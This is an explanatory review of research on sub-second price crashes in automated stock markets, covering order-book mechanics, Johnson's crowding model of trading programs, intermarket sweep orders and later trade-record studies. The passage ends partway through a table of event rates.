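# Automated agents that interact faster than people can react: the evidence from market data

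## How automated markets work and what counts as a sub-second event

In automated trading, computer programs send, change and cancel orders on a financial exchange without a person approving each one. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades between buyers and sellers in the early 2000s, but trading in most major kinds of asset is now almost entirely electronic. The fastest programs belong to high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs trade very often, react in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or less, and hold what they buy only briefly.

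Exchanges keep time-stamped records of what these programs do, which are the best data available on many automated agents interacting faster than people can follow. The records are also relevant to how populations of AI agents may behave, where an AI agent is a program built on a learned model that acts on its own towards a goal. Much of the research concerns abrupt price moves. A sub-second event, also called a mini flash crash or an ultrafast extreme event (UEE), is a sharp one-way price move completed within about 1.5 seconds. A flash crash is a deep, mostly reversed price fall that lasts minutes and consists of many sub-second interactions.

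### The order book

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The exchange's computer matches each incoming order with the best-priced waiting order on the other side, and if several orders have the same price, the earliest trades first.

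The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, and the depth is the quantity waiting at each price. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) explains that limit orders add liquidity, while market orders and cancellations remove it.

In fast markets, traders cancel most limit orders before anyone trades with them. Farmer, Gillemot and colleagues, in *What really causes large price changes?*, counted 20.0 million limit orders and 14.2 million cancellations in 16 heavily traded London shares between 1999 and 2002. *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) reports a far higher rate in more recent data, with traders cancelling about 99.9% of limit orders in each of four sampled weeks.

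High-frequency traders earn money from this arrangement in two main ways. The first is quoting, in which a program keeps a buy order at $50.00 and a sell order at $50.02 in the book and gains two cents a share whenever impatient traders take both. The quoting firm risks a loss if the share's value changes before the program can move its orders. Suppose stock-index futures jump in Chicago and the share is now worth $50.10. The second way to earn money is to be the first to buy from the out-of-date sell order at $50.02, which gains eight cents a share at the quoting firm's expense.

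The other way to earn money is to trade against such outdated quotes first. Rival programs race to buy at the old price before the quoting firm's program can cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. Speed decides who profits because the exchange processes messages one at a time. Even if ten programs saw the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, one program's message would still be processed first, and that program would take the profit. Quoting fills the order book, but the threat of sniping gives every quoting program a reason to cancel at the first sign of trouble.

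### A worked example

In this example, a share last traded at $50.00, and buy orders for 2,000 shares are waiting at six prices. The higher prices are close together and the lower ones are further apart. A trader sends a market order to sell 900 shares in each of two cases. In the first, all the buy orders are still in place. In the second, other traders have already cancelled half the waiting shares at every price.

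| Buying price | Waiting, full book | Sold, full book | Waiting, thinned book | Sold, thinned book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| $49.99 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $49.95 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| $49.80 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $49.50 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $49.00 | 600 | 0 | 300 | 200 |

In the full book, the order empties three price levels and part of a fourth. The last shares sell at $49.80, a fall of 0.4%. In the thinned book, the last shares of the same order sell at $49.00, a fall of 2.0%. Halving the depth made the fall five times as large because the gaps between price levels widen further down the book. The size of the fall also depends on which orders are cancelled. If the traders had cancelled everything at $49.99, $49.80 and $49.00, which is also half of the 2,000 shares, the order would have stopped at $49.50, a fall of 1.0%.

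Real order books have such gaps. Farmer and colleagues found only about 30 orders on one side of the book at a typical moment, even in a heavily traded London share. Very large orders caused few of the big price jumps. Most jumps came when an order of ordinary size used up everything at the best price and the next occupied price was far away, so the distribution of large jumps closely matched the distribution of gaps. *Large stock price changes* reports a similar result with American data from 1997 and 2002: price moves of more than five standard deviations came mainly from a scarcity of waiting orders, and large trading volume explained little. Both sets of records date from before traders competed over microseconds, so a thin book can produce a large price jump without especially fast machines.

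Order books also refill after trades. *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) found that depth in Chinese shares recovered within about 20 updates of the best quotes after a market order, and that aggressive orders attracted more new limit orders. For a price to keep falling, selling has to use up buy orders faster than new ones arrive, or the traders who normally refill the book have to stop.

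### The Nanex definition

The data company Nanex, which records American market prices, introduced the definition of a sub-second event that most studies use. The traded price must fall at least ten times before it rises, all within 1.5 seconds, and the total drop must exceed 0.8%. The same criteria apply in reverse to price rises.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) adopts this rule and illustrates it with Goldman Sachs shares on 7 October 2008. The price fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds, over 58 trades and 86,000 shares, and immediately returned to its earlier level. The 2.0% fall in the worked example is large enough but would not qualify, because it contains only five downward ticks.

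The thresholds are conventions, and researchers vary them. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) requires ten trades in a one-way run, which is an easier test than ten price changes if several trades share a price. In *Mini Flash Crashes*, Laly and Petitjean (2019) allow 2.5 seconds because they argue that 1.5 seconds excludes obvious cases. Their example is a security with the ticker AMJ, which lost 6.5% and recovered in just under four seconds on 11 October 2011. They also describe the price's return to near its starting level as part of the phenomenon, but none of Nanex's three conditions requires it.

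Modest changes to the time limit seem to have little effect on the number of events found. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) raised the limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds for 100 American stocks for each year studied, and found 11% more events in 2014 and 7% more in 2021.

For cheap shares, the 0.8% size threshold adds almost nothing to the other two conditions. In the years these studies cover, American exchanges quoted most shares in one-cent steps, and ten such steps already exceed 0.8% of any price below $12.50. A $200 share has to fall by more than $1.60 to meet the threshold. Counts of events across shares or years therefore partly reflect how many cheap shares the sample contains.

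Broader changes in how events are identified affect findings about traders' behaviour as well as the event count. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, compared Nanex's events with samples selected by other rules. They concluded that the choice of rule is critical to judging what fast traders do during sudden price moves.

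### Too fast for people

The 1.5-second limit is slightly longer than the time a person needs to respond. *Brave new world*, a 2012 review by Johnson and Zhao for the British government, puts the limits of human response at roughly 600 to 800 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many other activities, noticing a cue and physically reacting to it takes about a second. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 sub-second events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, and the average one lasted 413 milliseconds, so it ended before an attentive person could have registered it.

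Programs react much faster. Aquilina and colleagues measured the fastest reaction to an exchange message in London in 2015 at 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and answer it. At these speeds, more than 3,500 successive rounds of action and reaction fit into the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds. Some firms run their trading logic on specially configured chips instead of in software. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, using nanosecond-precision timestamps (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second) from the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, treat these firms as a separate class, faster than other high-frequency traders.

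Flash crashes are slower than sub-second events. In the crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen. Johnson and Zhao argue that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt such a fall. No one can halt a fall within half a second, so the only possible safeguards are those that act automatically or were in place beforehand.

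### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Speed alone does not disrupt prices. The best measurement of ordinary fast interaction comes from the study by Aquilina and colleagues. Ordinary order-book data omit failed attempts, so they show who reached an outdated quote first but not who came second. The London Stock Exchange supplied the full message traffic for the 350 largest British companies at the request of Britain's financial regulator. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

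The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. This also had to happen too quickly for the second participant to have been reacting to the first. They set the time limit for each race by adding the exchange's processing time to the 29-microsecond minimum reaction time, with a cap of 500 microseconds.

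By this test, there were 537 races a day in an average share among the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. For these shares, the races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

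The average race in shares of one of the 100 largest companies was worth only about half a tick (here the smallest price step the exchange allows), or roughly £2. But there are many races, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market rules that eliminated them would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They also estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Races are a steady cost to the people on the other side of the trades, but they are not a sign of instability.

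The programs ran about 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies. The best-known count of sub-second events found only 18,520 in American shares over the five years from 2006 to 2011. The markets and years differ, but the gap is so wide that nearly all fast interaction must end without a price break.

The London data cannot show how often a race turns into something worse. The study valued each race by the price ten seconds later, so a plunge that reversed within ten seconds would barely affect that value. The test also excludes any participant who had time to respond to another, so it captures programs reacting together to the same news but not chains in which each program reacts to the one before.

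### What could cause a sub-second event

One large order can produce the whole fall, as in the worked example. The other programs then matter little, and most of the selling should trace back to a single sender. In the Goldman Sachs case, 57 of the 58 trades were marked as intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader keep trading at worse prices on one exchange while better prices remain deeper in the books of other exchanges. Golub and colleagues think aggressive use of these orders is the main cause of sub-second events.

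When traders withdraw their waiting orders, modest selling can cause a steep fall in price. If this is the cause, the spread should widen and depth should shrink before the price falls, and the fall should occur on little volume. Henrichs and colleagues favour this explanation, in which cancellations leave gaps in the order book and market orders then move the price across them, but they do not rule out others.

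The explanation that matters most for AI agents is a feedback loop among many agents. One program sells because the price has dropped, and its sale lowers the price again, which prompts another program to sell. Johnson and Zhao suspect a related cause, in which many similar algorithms move to the same side of the market at once. If a feedback loop caused the fall, the data should show orders from many separate senders, each acting at least one reaction time after the price change that prompted it, and the fall should stop if the programs ignored one another's trades.

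Public trade records give the price, size and time of each trade but not who sent the orders, so fifty-eight sales in 400 milliseconds look much the same whether they came from one sender or thirty. The causes can also combine. In the worked example, the sell order alone caused 0.4 percentage points of the 2.0% fall, and the cancellations caused the other 1.6. Those 1.6 points count as a withdrawal if the traders cancelled for reasons of their own, but as part of a feedback loop if they cancelled because the price had already begun to slip. The record of trades would be identical in either case.

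## The 2013 count of 18,520 sub-second events and the crowding explanation

The claim that crowds of similar programs produce sub-second events comes mainly from the physicist Neil Johnson, then at the University of Miami, and his collaborators. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) reported 18,520 such events in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011 and proposed a model of how they arise. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the study in September 2013 as "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time". Johnson and Zhao's review for the British government covers the same data in more statistical and mathematical detail.

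### The count

Nanex found the events by applying its own definition to a stream of prices recorded to the millisecond. The search covered financial and non-financial companies on the main American exchanges, and the review also lists exchanges in London and Winnipeg. There were about 14 events a day over the period's roughly 1,280 trading days, so the review's figure of "approximately ten" is too low.

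Fourteen events a day is not many for a whole stock market. Spread evenly over 5,000 stocks, they would amount to one event per stock about every 16 months. But individual events could be severe. On 1 October 2010, the stock with the ticker SMCI rose 26% in 25 milliseconds, over 31 consecutive upward ticks. On 4 November 2009, ABK fell 14%, also in 25 milliseconds. The percentage makes the ABK fall seem worse than it was, because the drop was only 22 cents on a share that cost about $1.57. At that price, any run of ten one-cent ticks is a move of more than 6%.

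The shortest events were the most common. About 3,000 lasted less than 100 milliseconds, about 2,000 lasted between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and roughly 200 lasted between 900 and 1,000 milliseconds.

### The claimed change near one second

Johnson and colleagues argue that the market behaves differently on timescales shorter than human reaction time. People and programs both influence prices over periods longer than one second. In shorter periods, people cannot respond in time, and the market enters what the researchers call an all-machine phase. Later experimenters looked for this change in laboratory markets.

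The main evidence is the distribution of event sizes. Price changes over longer periods roughly follow a power law, in which the share of events above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. If sub-second events do not follow a power law, a different process may be producing them.

The researchers fitted a power law to the sizes of all events above a minimum duration, then repeated the fit for different minimums. The fit was very good when they included only events longer than a second, but became poor as they added shorter ones. They place the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes (sudden rises). The review instead splits the data at one second. It reports p-values of 0.974 for crashes and 0.912 for spikes among the longer events, and no evidence of a power law among the shorter ones.

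In this kind of test, a high p-value favors the hypothesis, the reverse of the usual convention. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes the procedure, in which a computer generates many artificial samples from the best-fitting power law and measures how far each one strays from its own fitted curve. The p-value is the fraction of artificial samples that stray further than the real data. A value of 0.1 or less rules the power law out, but a high value shows only that a power law is plausible. In samples of 100 or fewer, the test typically fails to reject a power law even when the data come from a quite different distribution.

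Sample size is a serious problem here. If the counts kept falling with duration, fewer than 1,000 events lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and the researchers split these into crashes and spikes before testing them. More than 17,000 events lasted less than a second. The test could therefore miss a large departure from a power law among the long events but detect a tiny one among the short events. Lowering the minimum duration also enlarges the sample, so the p-value could fall sharply even if long and short events had the same distribution of sizes, as long as that distribution was not a perfect power law.

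Johnson and Zhao have better evidence that the sizes differ. They sorted the events by duration into 15 groups, each spanning 100 milliseconds, and compared the groups with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Events longer than a second had a different size distribution from those a few hundred milliseconds shorter. Small samples make such a difference harder to detect, so they are unlikely to have caused it.

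It is less clear whether the change is abrupt. The average size rises steeply above one second, but the review also describes a "gradual shifting" of the size distribution from one range of durations to the next. As Johnson and Zhao point out, longer events are larger partly because they have more time to grow. This would be true whether or not people were trading.

The match with human reaction times is also only approximate. The 650 milliseconds includes only the time the grandmaster takes to recognize checkmate, and a trader would also have to send an order. Johnson and colleagues suggest that crashes have the lower threshold because most investors own shares and react to falls as quickly as they can. Their explanation is reasonable, but they had no data on people's reactions to test this.

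### The link with the 2008 crisis

The number of events rose sharply in the second half of 2008. The ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions, which Johnson and colleagues describe as major international banks. They compare the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can appear before or during a larger break.

Johnson went further in interviews. In Vice's *Did robotraders know the financial crisis was coming*, he said that sub-second events had begun to increase a year or more before the crash, and named Lehman Brothers, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs among the worst-affected companies. He thought the programs had detected the banks' weakness early, but he did not say that they caused the crisis. In Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*, he said the data strongly suggested a connection between these events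 and market movements over days and weeks.

Ordinary volatility could explain much of this. Johnson and Zhao found that months with larger price swings generally had more events, and bank shares swung especially widely during the crisis. Some bank shares, including Lehman's, also fell below $12.50, where the 0.8% threshold has almost no effect. The review and the 2012 paper do not adjust the ranking of shares for either effect, so banks may rank high more because of their share prices than because of the programs trading them.

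Doyne Farmer, who co-wrote the London study of gaps in the order book, was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute when the findings first appeared. According to the institute, he warned in February 2012 against drawing correlations about computerised trading before researchers had done more statistical analysis. Johnson and Zhao write that establishing causes would require more detailed and confidential trading data.

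### How the crowding model works

The model adapts the El Farol problem, in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too full. In the market version, N agents choose to buy or sell at each step. The price moves in proportion to net orders, the number of buyers minus the number of sellers.

Agents do best when they are in the minority. Johnson and Zhao give the example of a trader with 100 units of cash and a share priced at 10. If the trader buys while most others are selling, the share costs 9. If the trader then sells while most others are buying, it sells for 10, which leaves the trader with 101 units. A trader who sides with the majority both times buys at 11, sells at 10 and ends up with 99.

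All agents see the same history, which records whether the price rose or fell in each of the last m steps. If m is 2, there are four possible histories: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. A strategy is a fixed list that assigns "buy" or "sell" to each history, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Many of these are nearly the same. The model's behaviour depends mainly on a smaller set in which any two strategies are exact opposites or agree on half of the histories. This set has 2^(m+1) members, or eight when m is 2.

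Each agent starts with a few randomly chosen strategies, often two. After every step, it adds a point to each strategy that would have put it in the minority and takes a point from each of the others. It then follows its highest-scoring strategy, or sits out if even that one has done badly recently.

Crowds form because there are not enough different strategies to go round. Agents that hold the same high-scoring strategy all start using it at about the same time, without communicating. The condition for crowding is

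η = 2^(m+1) / N < 1,

which means that there are more agents than distinct strategies. With 101 agents, a memory of five steps gives 64 strategies and the market is crowded. A memory of six steps gives 128 strategies and it is not. With a memory of two steps, there are about 13 agents for every strategy.

Johnson and Zhao expect fast trading programs to meet this condition because a program that must act within milliseconds has little time to consult past data or run complicated calculations. Firms also hire from the same pool of people, who have similar training and attend the same conferences. Two firms could therefore adopt almost the same strategy without knowing it, since both keep their programs secret. Johnson and Zhao think people add variety because they can override their programs in many different ways.

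To see how the model produces a crash, suppose that m is 3 and the most popular strategy is to sell after three falls in a row. Once the price has fallen three times, the crowd sells and the price falls again. The last three moves are still all falls, so the crowd sells again. The strategy loses points each time because its users are in the majority, and eventually they abandon it. The price can then rebound through the same process in reverse. If each step takes 2 milliseconds, as the researchers suggest, ten consecutive falls take 20 milliseconds. The model combines correlated behaviour with a feedback loop, since the agents share a rule and each fall triggers more selling.

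### Why crowds make price moves larger

When agents act independently, their orders mostly cancel out. Suppose each of 100 agents tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share. Each choice has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent choices add up, so the net orders have a variance of 100. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical imbalance, is therefore 10 shares. If all 100 agents follow the same coin toss, the imbalance is always 100 shares. With 10,000 agents, the typical imbalance is 100 shares if they act independently and 10,000 shares if they all follow the same toss.

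Real crowds would include only some of the agents. Suppose 30 out of 101 agents act together and the other 71 act independently. The crowd contributes 30² = 900 to the variance and the others contribute 71, so the typical imbalance is about 31 shares, three times what it would be if all the agents acted independently. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* (Hart and Johnson, 2002) explains that agents with the opposite strategy can offset a crowd. If 20 of the other 71 agents always do the opposite of the crowd, the two groups together contribute (30 − 20)² = 100 and the remaining 51 agents contribute 51, so the typical imbalance drops to about 12 shares.

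In the crowded regime there are few such opponents. Nearly every agent holds at least one decent strategy, so hardly any have to use the worst one. For agents with two strategies each, Johnson and colleagues derive a lower limit for the standard deviation of

σ = N × √[(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / (3 × 2^(m+1))],

and an upper limit √2 times as large. These formulas assume that nearly all agents trade at every step. The table applies them to a memory of two steps.

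| Number of agents | Typical imbalance, independent agents | Typical imbalance, crowding model | Imbalance if all agents act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10 | 20 to 29 | 101 |
| 1,010 | 32 | 205 to 289 | 1,010 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 2,045 to 2,893 | 10,100 |

With 101 agents, crowding makes the typical imbalance two to three times as large as it would be for independent agents. With 10,100 agents, the imbalance is 20 to 29 times as large. Adding agents therefore does little to smooth out a market if the newcomers choose from the same few strategies. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to seven small language models competing for a limited resource. If the models form groups of three, three and one, the variance is at most 19, compared with 49 if all seven act together.

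Johnson and colleagues also used the model to calculate how the swings could be reduced. Adding agents with random strategies could shrink an event by a factor of up to √2, or about 30%. Adding agents whose strategies oppose the most popular ones could shrink it about tenfold, but someone would first have to know which strategies were popular. They did not test either remedy in a market.

### Whether crowds caused the events

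The Nanex data do not identify traders, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing their explanation from others may require data on who made each trade. Johnson and Zhao say that the model's resemblance to the data does not prove the model correct. More than a decade later, Henrichs and colleagues still describe the causes of these events as disputed.

The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it appears. The model's equations don't place the change between regimes at one second. The researchers made that link by arguing that faster trading means shorter memory and fewer strategies. They did not measure the number of agents, the length of their memories or the variety of their strategies in the real market, so they could not check whether η falls below 1 near human reaction times. Crowding is also not the only explanation that predicts more short events, since a single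 large order can run through several price levels within milliseconds.

The model also leaves out the order book. In effect, it assumes constant depth, because a given imbalance always moves the price by the same amount. In the example of the 900-share order, the loss of depth accounted for most of the fall. A model with constant depth cannot separate the effect of a surge of selling in a real crash from the effect of a shortage of waiting buy orders.

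Johnson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that market rules alone explain the events. Crashes and spikes occurred at almost the same rate throughout the period. A rule that applies only to falling prices should have affected the two differently. The uptick rule is an example, because it restricts short selling (the sale of borrowed shares) when a price is dropping.

This argument works against one-sided rules, but many rules apply equally to buying and selling. One is an American regulation that protects only the best price on each exchange from being bypassed, and Golub and colleagues blame the use of intermarket sweep orders under it. The 2012 paper also contains no test for mistaken trades. The university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), therefore overstates the findings when it presents regulations and mistaken trades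 as ruled out.

Johnson and Zhao also consider outside news an unlikely cause because the events are so brief. This reasoning is persuasive for news that people have to read, but a trading program can treat a price change on another exchange as news and respond within microseconds. Many programs could then sell together because of a shared signal, even if none reacted to the others. Later studies of individual trades point to a single large order as a simpler cause for most events.

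## Later studies of trade records: large orders, thin order books and changing rates

In 2012, the year Johnson and colleagues presented their crowding model, Golub and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for many of the same events. They studied the four months with the most events, which contain 5,140 cases, more than a quarter of the 18,520. They argue that most sub-second events occur when a large order runs through one exchange's order book while better prices are still available on others, which American trading rules allow.

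### Sweep orders and the best-quote rule

American shares trade on many exchanges at once. Rule 611, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, generally forbids an exchange to trade at a worse price than the best quote on another exchange. The SEC's notice in the Federal Register calls such a trade a trade-through. The rule covers only the best price on each exchange, so orders at the next price have no protection, however many there are.

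The eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, lists exceptions to the rule, including one for intermarket sweep orders. A trader using these sends orders to several exchanges at once, including enough to fill each exchange's protected best quote. The trader can then sell the rest on a single exchange at any price down to a stated limit. In this example, two exchanges have the following buy orders for the same share.

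| Buying price | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 200 |
| $49.99 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $49.80 | 200 | 0 |
| $49.50 | 400 | 0 |

A trader wants to sell 1,000 shares immediately. The rule requires the trader to send exchange B an order for the 200 shares at its best quote. The trader sends the other 800 to exchange A, where 300 sell at $50.00, 200 at $49.80 and 300 at $49.50. The price on exchange A has dropped by 1.0%, although buyers on exchange B still want 1,000 shares at $49.99. If the trader had sent 700 shares to exchange B and 300 to exchange A, the lowest price would have been $49.99.

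Automatic routing can produce the same result from an ordinary order. If an exchange receives a sell order while another exchange has a higher bid, the first exchange forwards enough shares to fill that bid. It can then execute the rest in its own book, even if the other exchange has plenty of buyers one cent below that bid.

The SEC's *Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) sets out a plan, dated 11 June 2026, to abolish the rule. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects repeal in the first quarter of 2027. Repeal would partly test the explanation, since the number of events should change if the rule plays a large part in causing them. However, traders would no longer need the sweep exception, so researchers might lose the marks that identify these orders.

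### How many events began with a sweep

Golub and colleagues classified an event as sweep-initiated if all its trades carried the sweep mark, though the first few could lack it if they took place within the best quotes of the previous second. By this test, 67.85% of the events began with sweep orders. Another 4.64% fitted the pattern of automatic routing, and 27.51% fitted neither.

The fall in Goldman Sachs shares on 7 October 2008 was one of the sweep-initiated events. The price began near $118, and all but the first of the 58 trades on the New York Stock Exchange carried the sweep mark. The average trade was for nearly 1,500 shares and lowered the price by about three cents. The price recovered immediately, which would make sense if only that exchange had run short of buy orders and buyers elsewhere were still offering close to $118.

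Other figures suggest that prices on different exchanges briefly diverged. Normally the best buying price in the whole market is below the best selling price. In the minute before an event, it equalled or exceeded the best selling price in 8% of quotes. That share rose to 24% just after the event, then averaged 8% over the following minute.

Sweep orders were also much more common during the events than in ordinary trading, making up 87% of trades in the average event. By comparison, research that Golub and colleagues cite found that they made up 32% of trading volume on the day of the May 2010 flash crash. Sweeps were also concentrated in particular events. If each trade independently had an 87% chance of being a sweep, only about 7% of events with 19 trades, the average number, would consist entirely of sweeps. The exception for early trades makes this comparison inexact, but it can hardly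 explain the whole difference between 7% and 68%.

However, the mark does not identify the sender, so many programs sending small sweep orders in response to one another would also produce a sweep-initiated event. The Goldman Sachs fall may have involved several orders, because an exchange normally executes a single order in one pass and 400 milliseconds is a long time for one sweep. Slow reporting of the trades could also explain the duration. The collapse of BATS shares on 23 March 2012 certainly involved more than one order. BATS, an exchange operator, was selling its own shares to the public for the first time, and a series of sweep orders on the rival exchange Nasdaq took the price from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds.

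Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders themselves. This is weak evidence, since brokers can also send them and may do so for a slow client such as a pension fund.

### Looking for large orders in the quotes

The data in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* did not identify sweeps, so Braun and colleagues looked for large orders in another way. They found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008 among 478 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each fall, they measured the largest single drop in the best buying price from one quote to the next, and for each rise, the largest single increase in the best selling price. A large order should move the quote in one big step, rather than the many small steps expected from a series of small orders.

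A single step moved the quote by at least 0.5% in 57% of falls and 60% of rises. In 40% of falls and 45% of rises, a single step reached 0.8%, enough on its own to meet Nanex's size threshold. Braun and colleagues conclude that even a human trader could cause many of these events with one large order.

The 2017 preprint of *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* called large orders the main cause of at least 60% of the events. The version published in 2018 says only that most events are "not necessarily" due to feedback among fast programs. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a step of 0.5% accounts for little more than a third of the average fall of 1.39%.

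The word "large" is also misleading, because it refers to the change in price, not the number of shares. An order of ordinary size can cause a large change if it reaches a wide gap between prices in the order book. The best buying price can even drop without a sale if the traders who quoted it cancel their orders.

Timestamps accurate only to the second make it harder to tell these cases apart. The data give the order of trades within each second but not the intervals between them, so the researchers spaced the trades evenly. If a second contained ten trades, all within 20 milliseconds, they would appear to be 100 milliseconds apart. The researchers also raised the time limit for an event from 1.5 to 2 seconds. A one-way run of prices is still visible in such data, but nobody can tell whether one program had time to react to another's trade.

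Henrichs and colleagues, from the same research group, removed much of this problem by repeating the test with finer timestamps, in milliseconds for 2014 and nanoseconds for 2021. Between 40% and 62% of events included a quote step of more than 0.5%, depending on the year and the direction of the move. The large steps are therefore not a product of the crude timestamps or the financial crisis, but these figures don't show whether large orders or thin books caused them.

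### Evidence of thin order books

Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues found many empty price levels in a typical order book for Goldman Sachs and very few in one for Apple. The same order would therefore have moved the price of Goldman Sachs shares further than that of Apple shares.

The later data also point to thin order books. Henrichs and colleagues counted the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved by 0.8%. The biggest quote steps tended to occur when few shares had changed hands. If unusually large orders had caused them, the biggest steps should have come with heavy trading.

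The average spread also widened before the events began, which suggests that traders were already withdrawing orders or placing fewer new ones. In their earlier sample, Golub and colleagues found instead that the spread on the exchange where the event took place was steady at about 0.46% of the share price for the minute before, then averaged 1.32% for the minute after. The spread between the best prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24% to 0.58%.

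These results may not conflict. Golub and colleagues plotted the spread against clock time, while Henrichs and colleagues looked at the 400 spread observations before each event. In a busy market, 400 observations could take very little time, so a brief widening might be hard to see on a chart covering a minute. The results may also differ because Henrichs and colleagues included trading before the market's official opening at 9:30 a.m. and after its close at 4:00 p.m. Most of their events fell soon after one of these two times, when many traders routinely cancel their orders, so some of the widening may have little to do with the event that followed.

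Henrichs and colleagues argue that feedback among programs is an unlikely cause, because there is too little trading at these times for reactions to build on one another. They conclude that it does not matter whether people or programs are trading. The first point is plausible for events outside normal hours, but the conclusion is too strong. A program that cancels an order because the price has just moved is reacting to other traders, even if it never sells a share. The researchers could not see most cancellations directly or tell who made them, because their data contain only trades and best quotes.

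### Events in several shares at once

A single order in one share cannot explain why several companies' shares sometimes fell suddenly at the same time. Braun and colleagues recorded eight such falls within one second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, in the shares of six energy companies on four exchanges. Three were in Valero Energy, each on a different exchange.

This was an extreme case, but smaller groups were fairly common. About 9% of the seconds with an event had more than one, and those seconds contained 1,015 of the 5,529 events (18%).

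One trader selling a whole group of energy shares could have caused the December falls. So could correlated behaviour, with many programs reacting to the same drop in the oil price, or a feedback loop, with programs selling one company's shares because another's had fallen. Timestamps in whole seconds cannot distinguish these explanations because they cannot show which share moved first.

### How far prices recovered

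Both research groups' explanations imply that a price should recover if nothing about the company has changed. Braun and colleagues measured this with a recovery ratio,

η_n = (P_end − P_n) / (P_end − P_start),

where P_start is the price when the event began, P_end is the price when it ended, and P_n is the price n trades later. A ratio of 0 means no recovery, and a ratio of 1 means full recovery. If a price drops from $50.00 to $49.00 and then trades at $49.80, the ratio is 0.8.

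About 25% of the events had almost recovered (which the researchers defined as a ratio of at least 0.8) after a single trade. Fewer than 40% recovered completely during the 100 trades they followed, and about 30% had still regained less than a fifth of the move. In about 2% of cases, a fall led straight into further falls, which Braun and colleagues compare to aftershocks.

The recoveries after one trade may exaggerate how quickly the order book refilled. When a large sell order uses up the nearest buy orders, the sell orders on the other side of the book stay where they were. The next buyer then pays roughly the old price, so the ratio jumps towards 1 even if nobody has replaced the used-up buy orders. Golub and colleagues measured wide spreads for a full minute after events, which suggests that order books often took longer to refill than the trade prices imply.

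Recovery patterns were similar in 2014 and 2021. Henrichs and colleagues found that the first 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether a price would recover. In 2021, sudden rises were less likely to reverse than sudden falls. They attribute this difference to traders' optimism in a rising market. A price that does not recover may reflect real news or a lasting change in demand, so the 30% of events with little recovery are harder to dismiss as accidents caused by a thin order book.

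### Whether the events became more common

The two studies from the Duisburg group allow a rough comparison over 14 years. Dividing the number of events by the number of shares and years gives the following rates.

| Period | Shares | Time limit | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 2 seconds | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 1.5 seconds | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2014 | 100 | 2 seconds | 585 | 5.9 |
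| 2021 | 100 | 1.5 seconds | 1,461 | 14.6 |
| 2021, without 28 January | 100 | 1.5 seconds | 969 | 9.7 |
| 2021 | 100 | 2 seconds | 1,564 | 15.6 |

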